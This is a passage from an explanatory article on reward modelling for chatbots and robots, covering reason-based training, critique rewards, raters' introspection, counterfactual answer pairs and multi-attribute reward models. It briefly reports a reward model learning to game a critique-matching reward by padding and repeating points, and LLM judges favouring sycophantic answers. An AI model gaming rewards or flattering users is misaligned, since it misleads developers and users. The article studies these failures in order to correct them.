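RFP, the researchers' adaptation of Pragmatic Feature Preferences, trains the reward so that the chosen movement scores higher along the reason's direction, but the reward can still depend on colour. ReCouPLe has a similar weakness without its consistency loss, the term that restrains the remaining part. Removing this loss lowered mean accuracy on the two colour-swapped tasks from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% that the ordinary model reached with the same tasks.

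Raters may not need to explain every choice. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss on the rest, ReCouPLe-EC still reached 78% accuracy on Pick. It also benefited more from extra data than the ordinary model trained on both tasks. When the researchers doubled the pairs to 2,000 per task, its accuracy rose to 91%, compared with 69% for the ordinary model.

ReCouPLe-EC did not score highest on every task. When the researchers trained on four tasks using numbers rather than images, it scored 86.0% on Pull after the swap. The ordinary model scored 90.7% when trained on all four tasks and 86.7% when trained on Pull alone, while RFP scored highest at 91.3%. On Pick, ReCouPLe-EC had a small lead over the ordinary four-task model, 77% to 71%. All these figures are averages over three runs, so small gaps may be due to chance. When trained from images, however, ReCouPLe-EC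 scored 98% on Pull, compared with 59% for the ordinary four-task model.

A program, rather than people, supplied all of these reasons. It attached the same true sentence to every pair of cubes. In another set of tasks, where a robot moves a puck, the program calculated how much each attribute contributed to the difference in reward and then drew a reason at random, favouring the largest contributions. Basu and colleagues had assumed that people name attributes in much the same way. After training on three of these tasks, ReCouPLe-EC predicted 66% of the choices in a fourth, unseen task, compared with 55% for the ordinary model, though the test had only 100 pairs. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

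### Why the tasks needed opposite colours

The word "larger" can't have separated size from colour by itself. T5 learned from text, so its vector for "the cube is larger" has no connection to the size of a cube in the robot's data until training begins. If ReCouPLe were trained only on Pick, the network could represent redness along the reason's direction, and every loss would be as low as if it had represented size there. The ordinary model's task description, "pick up larger cube to target sphere", also contained the word "larger", but that model still relied on colour.

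The second task supplies the missing evidence. Each task alone has poor overlap, but together they contain large red cubes and large blue ones. The ordinary model gained only 6 points on Pick from this, probably because each task has its own vector t, which makes it possible to reward red in one task and blue in the other. A shared reason makes this harder. Both tasks use the same direction m, so if the position along it measured redness, it would favour the chosen movement in Pick and the rejected one in the other task. Size favours the chosen movement in both. (A network that recognised the task from the scene could still encode "red here, blue there", so the shared reason discourages the error without ruling it out.)

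By this argument, most of the gain would disappear if the larger cube were the same colour in every task. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, since they never trained ReCouPLe on a single task or on only Pick and Pull, both of which have a red larger cube. In another test, the background colour was the misleading attribute, and ReCouPLe-IC scored 79% and 90% on the two tasks, compared with 37% and 23% for the ordinary model. But the colours were again reversed between tasks. The experiments therefore show that reasons help a model combine evidence from different tasks, but not that reasons can replace evidence missing from all of them.

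### Critiques of chatbot answers

Reward models for chatbots have an advantage here, because they usually start from a language model that has already partly learned what "inaccurate" means. A generative reward model uses this by writing a critique of two answers before it names the better one. Developers commonly train it with reinforcement learning and reward it only for naming the right answer, which a random guess does half the time.

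Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that such training produces correct verdicts with bad reasons. In one example, a rater prefers one account of the French Revolution because the other contains historical errors. The reward model picks the same account, but its critique describes both as accurate and praises the structure of the chosen one. The researchers compared several models' critiques with those raters had written for HelpSteer3, a public dataset. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters.

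Their remedy is to reward the critique as well. A separate language model extracts the main points from the rater's critique and the reward model's critique and measures how well they match. The measure, F1, combines the share of the rater's points that the reward model found with the share of the reward model's points that the rater also made. If the rater made two points and the reward model made three, including both of the rater's, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. The reward in training is then:

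| Output of the reward model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 to decide how much the critique counts. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, and rewarding critiques regardless of the verdict lowered accuracy. Only HelpSteer3 supplied human critiques. For the rest of the 164,000 training pairs, another model predicted each critique's reward, and the researchers kept updating that model as the critiques changed.

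Rewarding critiques improved a reward model with 7 billion parameters on all seven test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.4%, going by the individual results. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match them.)

The effect on a chatbot was larger. Wang and colleagues trained one language model with this reward model and another with a reward model that had learned from verdicts alone. Four AI judges compared the two language models' answers. The language model trained with the help of critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, although its margin ranged from about 5 points with one judge to 23 with another. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result.

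The reward model also learned to exploit the new reward. When the researchers counted only how many of the rater's points it had found, it learned to write too many points. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique, so they had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

A reward model's critique can match the rater's even if other attributes decided the model's verdict. For example, the model could choose an answer for its formatting and then write that the answer is factually correct. The tests don't set one attribute against another, so higher accuracy on them is only indirect evidence that the model rewards the right attributes.

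### Whether people know their own reasons

Raters might also choose for one reason and write down another. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and proposed that people explain a choice mostly by naming whatever seems a plausible cause.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by inventing differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A rater who tends to pick the answer on the left could likewise say they chose it because it was clearer.

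Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but note that no experimental programme had continued its work. They had by then developed choice-blindness experiments to study the question. People chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made.

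Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After some choices, they saw only one answer, labelled as their choice, and explained why it was better. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. They noticed 9% of these swaps.

| What the written reason described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
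| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Raters missed 91% of the swaps, but this is a poor estimate of how many reasons they invented. In over a third of cases, raters didn't object to the swap but still described the answer they had chosen, so their reasons may well have been genuine. The 21% who described the substitute are more worrying. One of them had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substitute as specific and accurate, though it describes Lucifer as a planet. Vague reasons such as "Good response. I like it" don't mention any attribute, so neither ReCouPLe nor a critique-based reward could learn much from them.

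Raters in Wu's study couldn't see both answers while they wrote their reasons, which made the swaps hard to notice. The study also shows only that people can justify a choice they didn't make, not that they misreport their reasons for choices they did make. But the reasons raters gave after missing a swap matched ordinary reasons in length and writing time, so a developer couldn't have used either measure to filter them out.

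### When self-reports are accurate

Other psychologists rejected Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that demand characteristics (cues about what an experimenter expects) undermine their evidence. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's position with that of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are valuable data when researchers combine them with other kinds.

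In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know their own attribute weights. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they estimated from each person's choices.

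The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were still lower than those of the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that people weren't just working out their weights from their own choices, as an outsider would have to.

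About half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, as ReCouPLe-EC assumes raters do, but only 15% did in the film study. The accuracy of participants' self-reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate, so a developer couldn't easily select good self-reporters in advance.

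The conditions favoured accurate reports. Participants saw the attributes named in a table, which chatbot answers don't come with, and were told to pay attention to how they made their choices. Their reports also summarised 100 choices, while a rater who gives a reason for each choice has to explain them one at a time. Raters can probably report the qualities they deliberately compare, such as whether a date is right, more accurately than influences they don't notice. Position was such an influence for the people choosing stockings, and length or formatting could be one for raters.

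A wrong reason can be worse than no reason. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and a rater picks the more detailed one but says it was more accurate. ReCouPLe-EC would train the network to raise the detailed answer's score along the direction for accuracy, while discouraging any reward for detail outside that direction. With enough wrong reasons like this, the reward model would treat detail as accuracy.

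## Comparing outcomes that differ in one attribute

A rater who gives the wrong reason for a choice can still make informative choices. A developer can take one answer, write a second version that is less detailed but otherwise the same, and ask the rater to choose between them. Because this controlled pair differs only in detail, no other attribute can explain the choice. The developer can also give both versions to a reward model to see whether detail changes the score, or add such pairs to the training data.

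Pairs of chatbot answers that differ in only one attribute are hard to make, because changing one attribute usually means rewriting the answer, which can change others too.

### What a few controlled pairs add

In the running example, 10,000 choices between correct, detailed answers and incorrect, brief ones showed only that the weights on correctness and detail add up to 2. Each set of weights that fits those choices predicts a different result for pairs that differ in only one of the two attributes.

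| Weights (correctness, detail) | Both correct: detailed chosen over brief | Both brief: correct chosen over incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the truth | 50% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 50% |

Suppose the rater judges 100 pairs of correct answers and picks the detailed one 50 times. The estimated weight on detail is 0, with a margin of error of about ±0.4. Since the two weights add up to 2, the estimated weight on correctness is 2, with about the same margin. These 100 controlled pairs therefore provide separate estimates of the two weights, which the 10,000 bundled comparisons could not.

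Exchange rates between attributes are harder to measure this way. Bundled comparisons couldn't distinguish weights of 2 and 1 on completeness and conciseness from weights of 5 and 4. In controlled pairs, a rater with weights of 2 and 1 would choose the more complete answer 88% of the time and the more concise one 73% of the time, while a rater with weights of 5 and 4 would do so 99% and 98% of the time. But the weights can be inferred from these rates only because raters sometimes pick the answer they value less, and only if they do so in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. A perfectly consistent rater would choose the better version in every controlled pair, which would show that both attributes matter but not their relative weights. To estimate those, the developer would still need pairs that set one attribute against the other.

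### Rewriting twice

A program can remove bold formatting without changing the words. To change an attribute such as sentiment or complexity, researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer, but the model tends to fix other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these side effects by rewriting the answer twice.

In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should dislike typos but shouldn't care about the first letter. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite one of these reviews so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it began with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. This gives two estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel:

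one rewrite: r(original) − r(rewrite) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

two rewrites: r(rewrite of the rewrite) − r(rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The first estimate, from one rewrite, includes the effect of the typos. The second, from two rewrites, compares two versions without typos, so it is correct. RATE averages the second kind of estimate over many texts. When Reber and colleagues added typos to more words, the estimates from one rewrite moved further from zero, while those from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

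The method provably gives the right average effect under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their influence on the reward must simply add to that of the attribute under test. GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction, so that side effect meets the first condition. Rewrites that change length may not meet it. A language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer, then delete them when it shortens the answer again. The two versions would then differ in content as well as length, and the second rewrite wouldn't cancel the difference.

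Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. It gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of the average rewards of long and short answers, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The developers of OffsetBias had tried to remove a bias towards length from FsfairX. Their model had improved less than the simple comparison indicated, and it may also have begun to penalise complexity.

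### Edits that reverse a verdict

RATE measures an average effect, but a developer may want to know why a reward model scored one particular answer above another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) edit the answers and check whether the model still scores the same one higher.

The method uses a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model identifies the relevant words in the two answers. Focusing on those words, it then rewrites the winning answer to make it worse on that attribute, or the losing answer to make it better. The reward model compares the edited answer with the other, unedited answer. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual.

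In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The reward model scores advice to revise bonding types and practise with a friend above a vague suggestion to read a book. Making the advice less specific, and so less helpful, lowers its reward, but it still scores above the suggestion. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" makes the advice less harmless, and it then scores below the suggestion. For this pair, only the change in harmlessness outweighed the original differences between the two answers.

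Counting reversals over many pairs shows which attributes a reward model is most sensitive to. The count also depends on how close the original comparisons were, because a small edit can reverse only a close one. Jiang and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so side effects of the rewrite can contribute to a reversal.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Measuring a reward model's sensitivity doesn't show whether the sensitivity is wrong. That requires human verdicts on the same pairs, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected for five attributes that are common in chatbots' answers:

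- Length, meaning extra words that add little information
- Structure, such as numbered lists in place of prose
- Jargon, meaning technical terms the reader doesn't need
- Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- Vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

They used 100 questions for each attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to increase the attribute, and then rewrote that version to reduce the attribute. As in RATE, the two rewrites formed the pair.

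Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the raters were Prolific workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Judging vagueness needed expertise, so the researchers rated those pairs themselves. This is a weakness because they knew what the study was about.

They then tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people chose it.

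The result for length is compatible with RATE's finding that the effect of length is smaller than previously thought. A rate of 60.1% indicates a fairly weak preference for length. The gap is large mostly because people disliked the longer versions.

For each pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much the two versions differed in the attribute and correlated this difference with which version was preferred. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly tended to prefer the version with less of the attribute, while the reward model tended to score the version with more of it higher.

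Some of this credit for jargon may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. In controlled pairs, people chose the version with jargon 20.9% of the time. The raters and questions were different, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap could also arise if answers with jargon tended to be better in other ways. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole answers could then have learned to reward the jargon itself.

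Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models and language models they tested disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs, which they call miscalibration. Part of this reflects disagreement among people. Individual raters differed from the majority 28% of the time on length and 26% on sycophancy, even though each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. On vagueness, raters differed from the majority only 14% of the time, while the reward models did so more than 50% of the time, so that result is much harder to attribute to disagreement among raters.

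Three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy that the humans didn't have.

### Retraining on edited answers

Counterfactual data augmentation means adding edited examples to the training data so that a model stops relying on an unwanted attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had the attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. In each new pair, the originally preferred answer is labelled better than this edited version. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per attribute and trained the reward models further on them. For the structure and jargon attributes, they also mixed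 in some ordinary comparisons.

In the final version of 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the version with the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for single attributes were uneven.

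| Attribute | Change in how often reward models favoured it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

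Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average improvement. For the other three attributes, the change in disagreement could be due to chance. Disagreement increased for sycophancy and structure, and Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had favoured sycophancy less than people did and structure about as much as people did.

The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. The preferred answer was already better before GPT-4o edited the other one, so these aren't controlled pairs. In the running example, they would compare a correct, brief answer with an incorrect, detailed one. The original data lacks this combination, so the new pairs are useful evidence. But they always label the correct answer as preferred, while a rater with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on detail would choose it only 88% of the time. A negative weight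 on detail fits these labels better than a weight of 0. The original comparisons determine only the sum of the weights, so they wouldn't stop the weight on detail from falling below 0.

A developer can avoid this by recording a tie between two answers that differ only in the unwanted attribute. If Δ is the difference between their rewards, the loss for a tie is:

tie loss = −½ × (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))

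The loss on a tie is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.13 when they differ by 2, whichever answer has the higher reward. Training on ties therefore pushes the weight on the unwanted attribute towards 0, whether that weight is positive or negative.

### Answers to other questions

To use ties this way, a developer seems to need a list of unwanted attributes and a way to edit each one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, need neither because they reuse existing answers. They mix in answers to other prompts to try to break the correlation between attributes, since two perfectly correlated attributes are impossible to tell apart.

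The algorithm shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers that belong to other prompts. This gives 14 new pairs per prompt:

- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The algorithm records the one that belongs as the winner, even if raters originally rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the algorithm records a tie.

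A detailed answer about French history is no use to someone who asked about tax. When it loses to a brief answer about tax, or ties with a brief and equally useless recipe, the reward model gets evidence that detail alone should not raise the reward. The same pairs provide similar evidence about bold text, emojis and attributes nobody has thought of.

Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues took a random half and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2% overall. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suspect that such artefacts matter less in maths and coding.

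They also trained chatbots with both reward models and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. The length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and answers became 29% shorter. Most of the benefit came from the pairs with a winner, since the win rate was still 51.7% without the ties.

None of these are controlled pairs, since answers to different questions differ in almost everything. The argument also assumes that an attribute has the same weight in irrelevant answers as in relevant ones. A neural network could learn to ignore detail when an answer is off topic and still reward it when the answer is on topic. The ties can't rule this out, because they contain no relevant answers. The pairs with a winner are slightly better evidence, but relevance alone is enough to explain them.

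### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edit answers to the right prompt, but deal with only one unwanted attribute, length. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write variants. Some variants kept the meaning and changed the length, and others kept roughly the same length and changed the content.

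The first kind tests whether a single attribute determined the ranking. Suppose a reward model scores answer A above a shorter answer B. If it scores B higher once A is as short as B, length probably determined the original ranking. The researchers classed a pair as biased if more than half of its variants reversed the ranking, and 47% of the pairs met this definition.

For each biased pair, the new training data rank B above the shortened A, and A above a version of A with the same length but worse content. The first comparison trains the reward model to rely less on length, and the second trains it to rely on content instead.

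Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which removes most of the bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Both final accuracies are about what a reward model would get by chance if it ignored both length and content.

The chatbots they trained provide better evidence that the reward model had learned something about content. Against a Llama 2 chatbot, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The uncorrected win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were 45% shorter.

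The researchers used a reward model instead of raters to evaluate the edited pairs, both to detect bias and to label the shortened answers. If that model evaluates content incorrectly, a reversal may replace one wrong label with another.

### Editing the attributes that should count

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which takes the opposite approach and edits the attributes that should matter. Crome doesn't need a list of unwanted attributes, which could be very long.

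A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, first lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, while changing as little else as possible. The algorithm always labels the better version as the winner. It also attaches pairs of answers, both original and edited, to unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie, much as RRM does. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence, and trains on them together with the original comparisons. The total loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs with a winner plus the tie loss on the others.

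In the running example, Crome would correct the incorrect, brief answer and leave it brief. Detail can't explain the corrected version's win, so the win is evidence for a weight on correctness. The ties that use unrelated questions then discourage a weight on detail.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2. These models read both answers at once rather than scoring each separately.

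| Questions | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

With Bradley–Terry reward models, Crome's lead over RRM was smaller, 85.5% to 83.5%, and RRM was more accurate on difficult chat questions. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect a verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When reward models picked the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick above the ordinary model's in 45% of cases and below it in 22%, with ties in the rest.

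Some of Crome's gain may come from Gemini's ability to produce correct answers rather than from the design of the pairs, since Gemini has to supply the right answer when it corrects a wrong one. The researchers repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, as the editor. Crome still beat RRM, which they take as a sign that the method itself works, but its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

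Crome's labels on the edited pairs also don't show how much an improvement in one attribute is worth relative to an improvement in another. A large improvement in factuality and a small improvement in clarity both count as wins.

### When an edit changes more than it should

All the methods that edit answers depend on a language model to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. An example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows how this can fail. One answer uses connected prose to describe research on clarification questions. The vague version covers more topics in less depth, but it also puts them under short headings. Reward models strongly favour structure, so structure could explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. Rewriting twice doesn't help if the language model adds headings whenever it makes an answer vaguer and removes them whenever it makes one more specific.

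Srivastava and colleagues also discuss how editing one attribute of an answer can change others. Making an answer clearer can make it longer, and paraphrasing it to vary its style can alter its content. They prefer using unrelated questions to paraphrasing, partly because it requires no rewriting. They also prove that the error from training on ideal edits grows only slowly with the number of unwanted attributes. But the proof assumes that editing a relevant attribute leaves the unwanted ones unchanged, which is often untrue of real edits.

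Some combinations of attributes can't exist. For example, "Paris" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of France, so a longer version must contain either more information or padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, which is close to asking for padding. People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, which shows that they dislike padding rather than long answers in general. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise all long answers, even when the question requires one.

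Kim and colleagues create answers that combine length and content in ways that seldom occur naturally. These answers improve overlap, but people may react to their oddness as well as to the attribute, and the weights inferred from those reactions may not apply to ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

### Who decides which attributes count

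Controlled pairs provide information about a rater only if that rater judges them. When training reward models, researchers have mostly labelled the pairs themselves, so the labels reflect the researchers' view of which attributes should count.

The result for structure shows the risk of correcting a preference that people share. People chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so there was little to correct. The new training pairs still penalised structure, and the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though the rise could be due to chance.

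RRM involves a broader decision of the same kind, because it treats every attribute that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact. Politeness and good grammar would often count as artefacts, since a reader can recognise both without knowing the question. If a polite answer and a rude one were both written for other prompts, the algorithm records a tie, although many raters would prefer the polite one.

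Crome uses a language model to decide which attributes are causally relevant. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* refers to attributes that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be" so, and the oracle is the language model. If the language model leaves out an attribute that raters value, Crome makes no edited pairs for that attribute, and the pairs labelled as ties may train the reward model to ignore it.

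Developers can check such decisions by first showing raters a sample of controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgement, so three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost about $300 per attribute. Sometimes a developer will want to overrule the raters. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so training against flattery needs a reason other than their choices.

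## Reward models with a separate score for each attribute

Controlled pairs and ties change what a reward model learns, but the model still gives each outcome a single score. Other reward models, like the one Peng and colleagues trained on mushrooms, score several attributes of each outcome separately and then combine the scores.

The reward is usually still a weighted sum, but a model now has to estimate how much of each attribute an answer has. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high reward that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who can see this split can set the weight on length to zero.

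Developers usually still estimate the weights from choices between whole outcomes, so correlated attributes cause the same problem as before. The attribute scores need separate evidence, and the methods differ mainly in where that evidence comes from.

### Scores from a prompted language model

The simplest way to get a score for each attribute is to prompt a language model to rate the answer. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, wrote prompts for 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and whether the answer is too long, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. They fitted a logistic regression to predict raters' choices from the differences between the two answers' scores. They used the fitted formula as the reward model, whereas Movva and colleagues used such a regression to study choices.

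They drew 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, hh-rlhf and SHP, which contains answers to questions that people posted online. To test the reward models, they had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt. Each reward model picked one, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random answer from the same 16.

| Reward model | Wins on hh-rlhf | Wins on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as rater | 81.0% | 67.2% |
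| Compositional, Flan-T5 as rater | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary, built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The bottom two rows are the fairest comparison because both reward models use the same language model. The compositional model was clearly better on hh-rlhf, but its lead on SHP is well within the margin of error. The top row comes from a single run.

The compositional model has only 14 weights to learn, so it fits less of the noise in its training data. Go and colleagues trained two reward models of each kind on separate halves of the data, then used one of each pair to pick the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of answers grew, the scores of the two ordinary models diverged, while those of the two compositional models stayed close. This agreement doesn't show that the compositional models were right, because both use the same 14 attributes and would agree even if raters cared about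 something missing from the list.

The largest weights were on general helpfulness, sufficient detail and factuality. General helpfulness is barely a single attribute, because a language model rates it by weighing correctness, detail and everything else against each other. Its score therefore still combines judgements about several attributes.

### Scores trained on ratings

Wang and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, learns its attribute scores from ratings. It is a language model with 8 billion parameters and 19 outputs, one for each attribute in a combination of eight datasets. If s₁(A) is answer A's score on the first attribute, training minimises the squared error:

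loss = (s₁(A) − rating₁(A))² + (s₂(A) − rating₂(A))² + … + (sₙ(A) − ratingₙ(A))²

Unlike a comparison that records only a win, the ratings also show how far apart two answers are.

A small gating network then reads the prompt and sets the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can get a large weight when a user asks about explosives and almost none when the question is about algebra. Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the gating network on ten datasets of comparisons, keeping the attribute scores fixed.

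Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with the score for verbosity. Since no weight can be negative, the reward would have favoured long answers whatever the gating network did. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted every score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.6 for correctness, and two answers have the same correctness score but one scores 1 higher on verbosity. After the adjustment, the wordier answer's correctness score is 0.6 lower than the other's. This is right if raters overrate the correctness of long answers, because the wordier answer is then less correct than its original score suggests. If long answers in the data really were more correct, the adjustment creates a bias against length. The correlation is the same in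 both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model it was built on. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. Some of the gain may come from the additional ratings and comparisons rather than from the separate scores. Removing the correlation with verbosity left other preferences in place, such as a strong preference for bold text, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured in *From Lists to Emojis*.

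Later work has tried to improve the weights. For each prompt, the reward model in *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. Liu and colleagues derive target weights for training from the preferred answer's attribute ratings, which they standardise and convert into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two attributes, a preferred answer that is one standard deviation above average on truthfulness and average on helpfulness gives target weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

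This treats the answer's qualities as evidence of what the rater cared about, but a high rating for truthfulness shows only that the answer was truthful. If the rejected answer was just as truthful, the choice gives no information about the weight on truthfulness, yet the target would still be 0.73.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Good attribute ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by people, has about 20,000 answers, while collections of comparisons run to hundreds of thousands. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use both to train one language model, SMORM, which has an overall score and a set of attribute scores:

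total loss = Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons + squared error on the ratings

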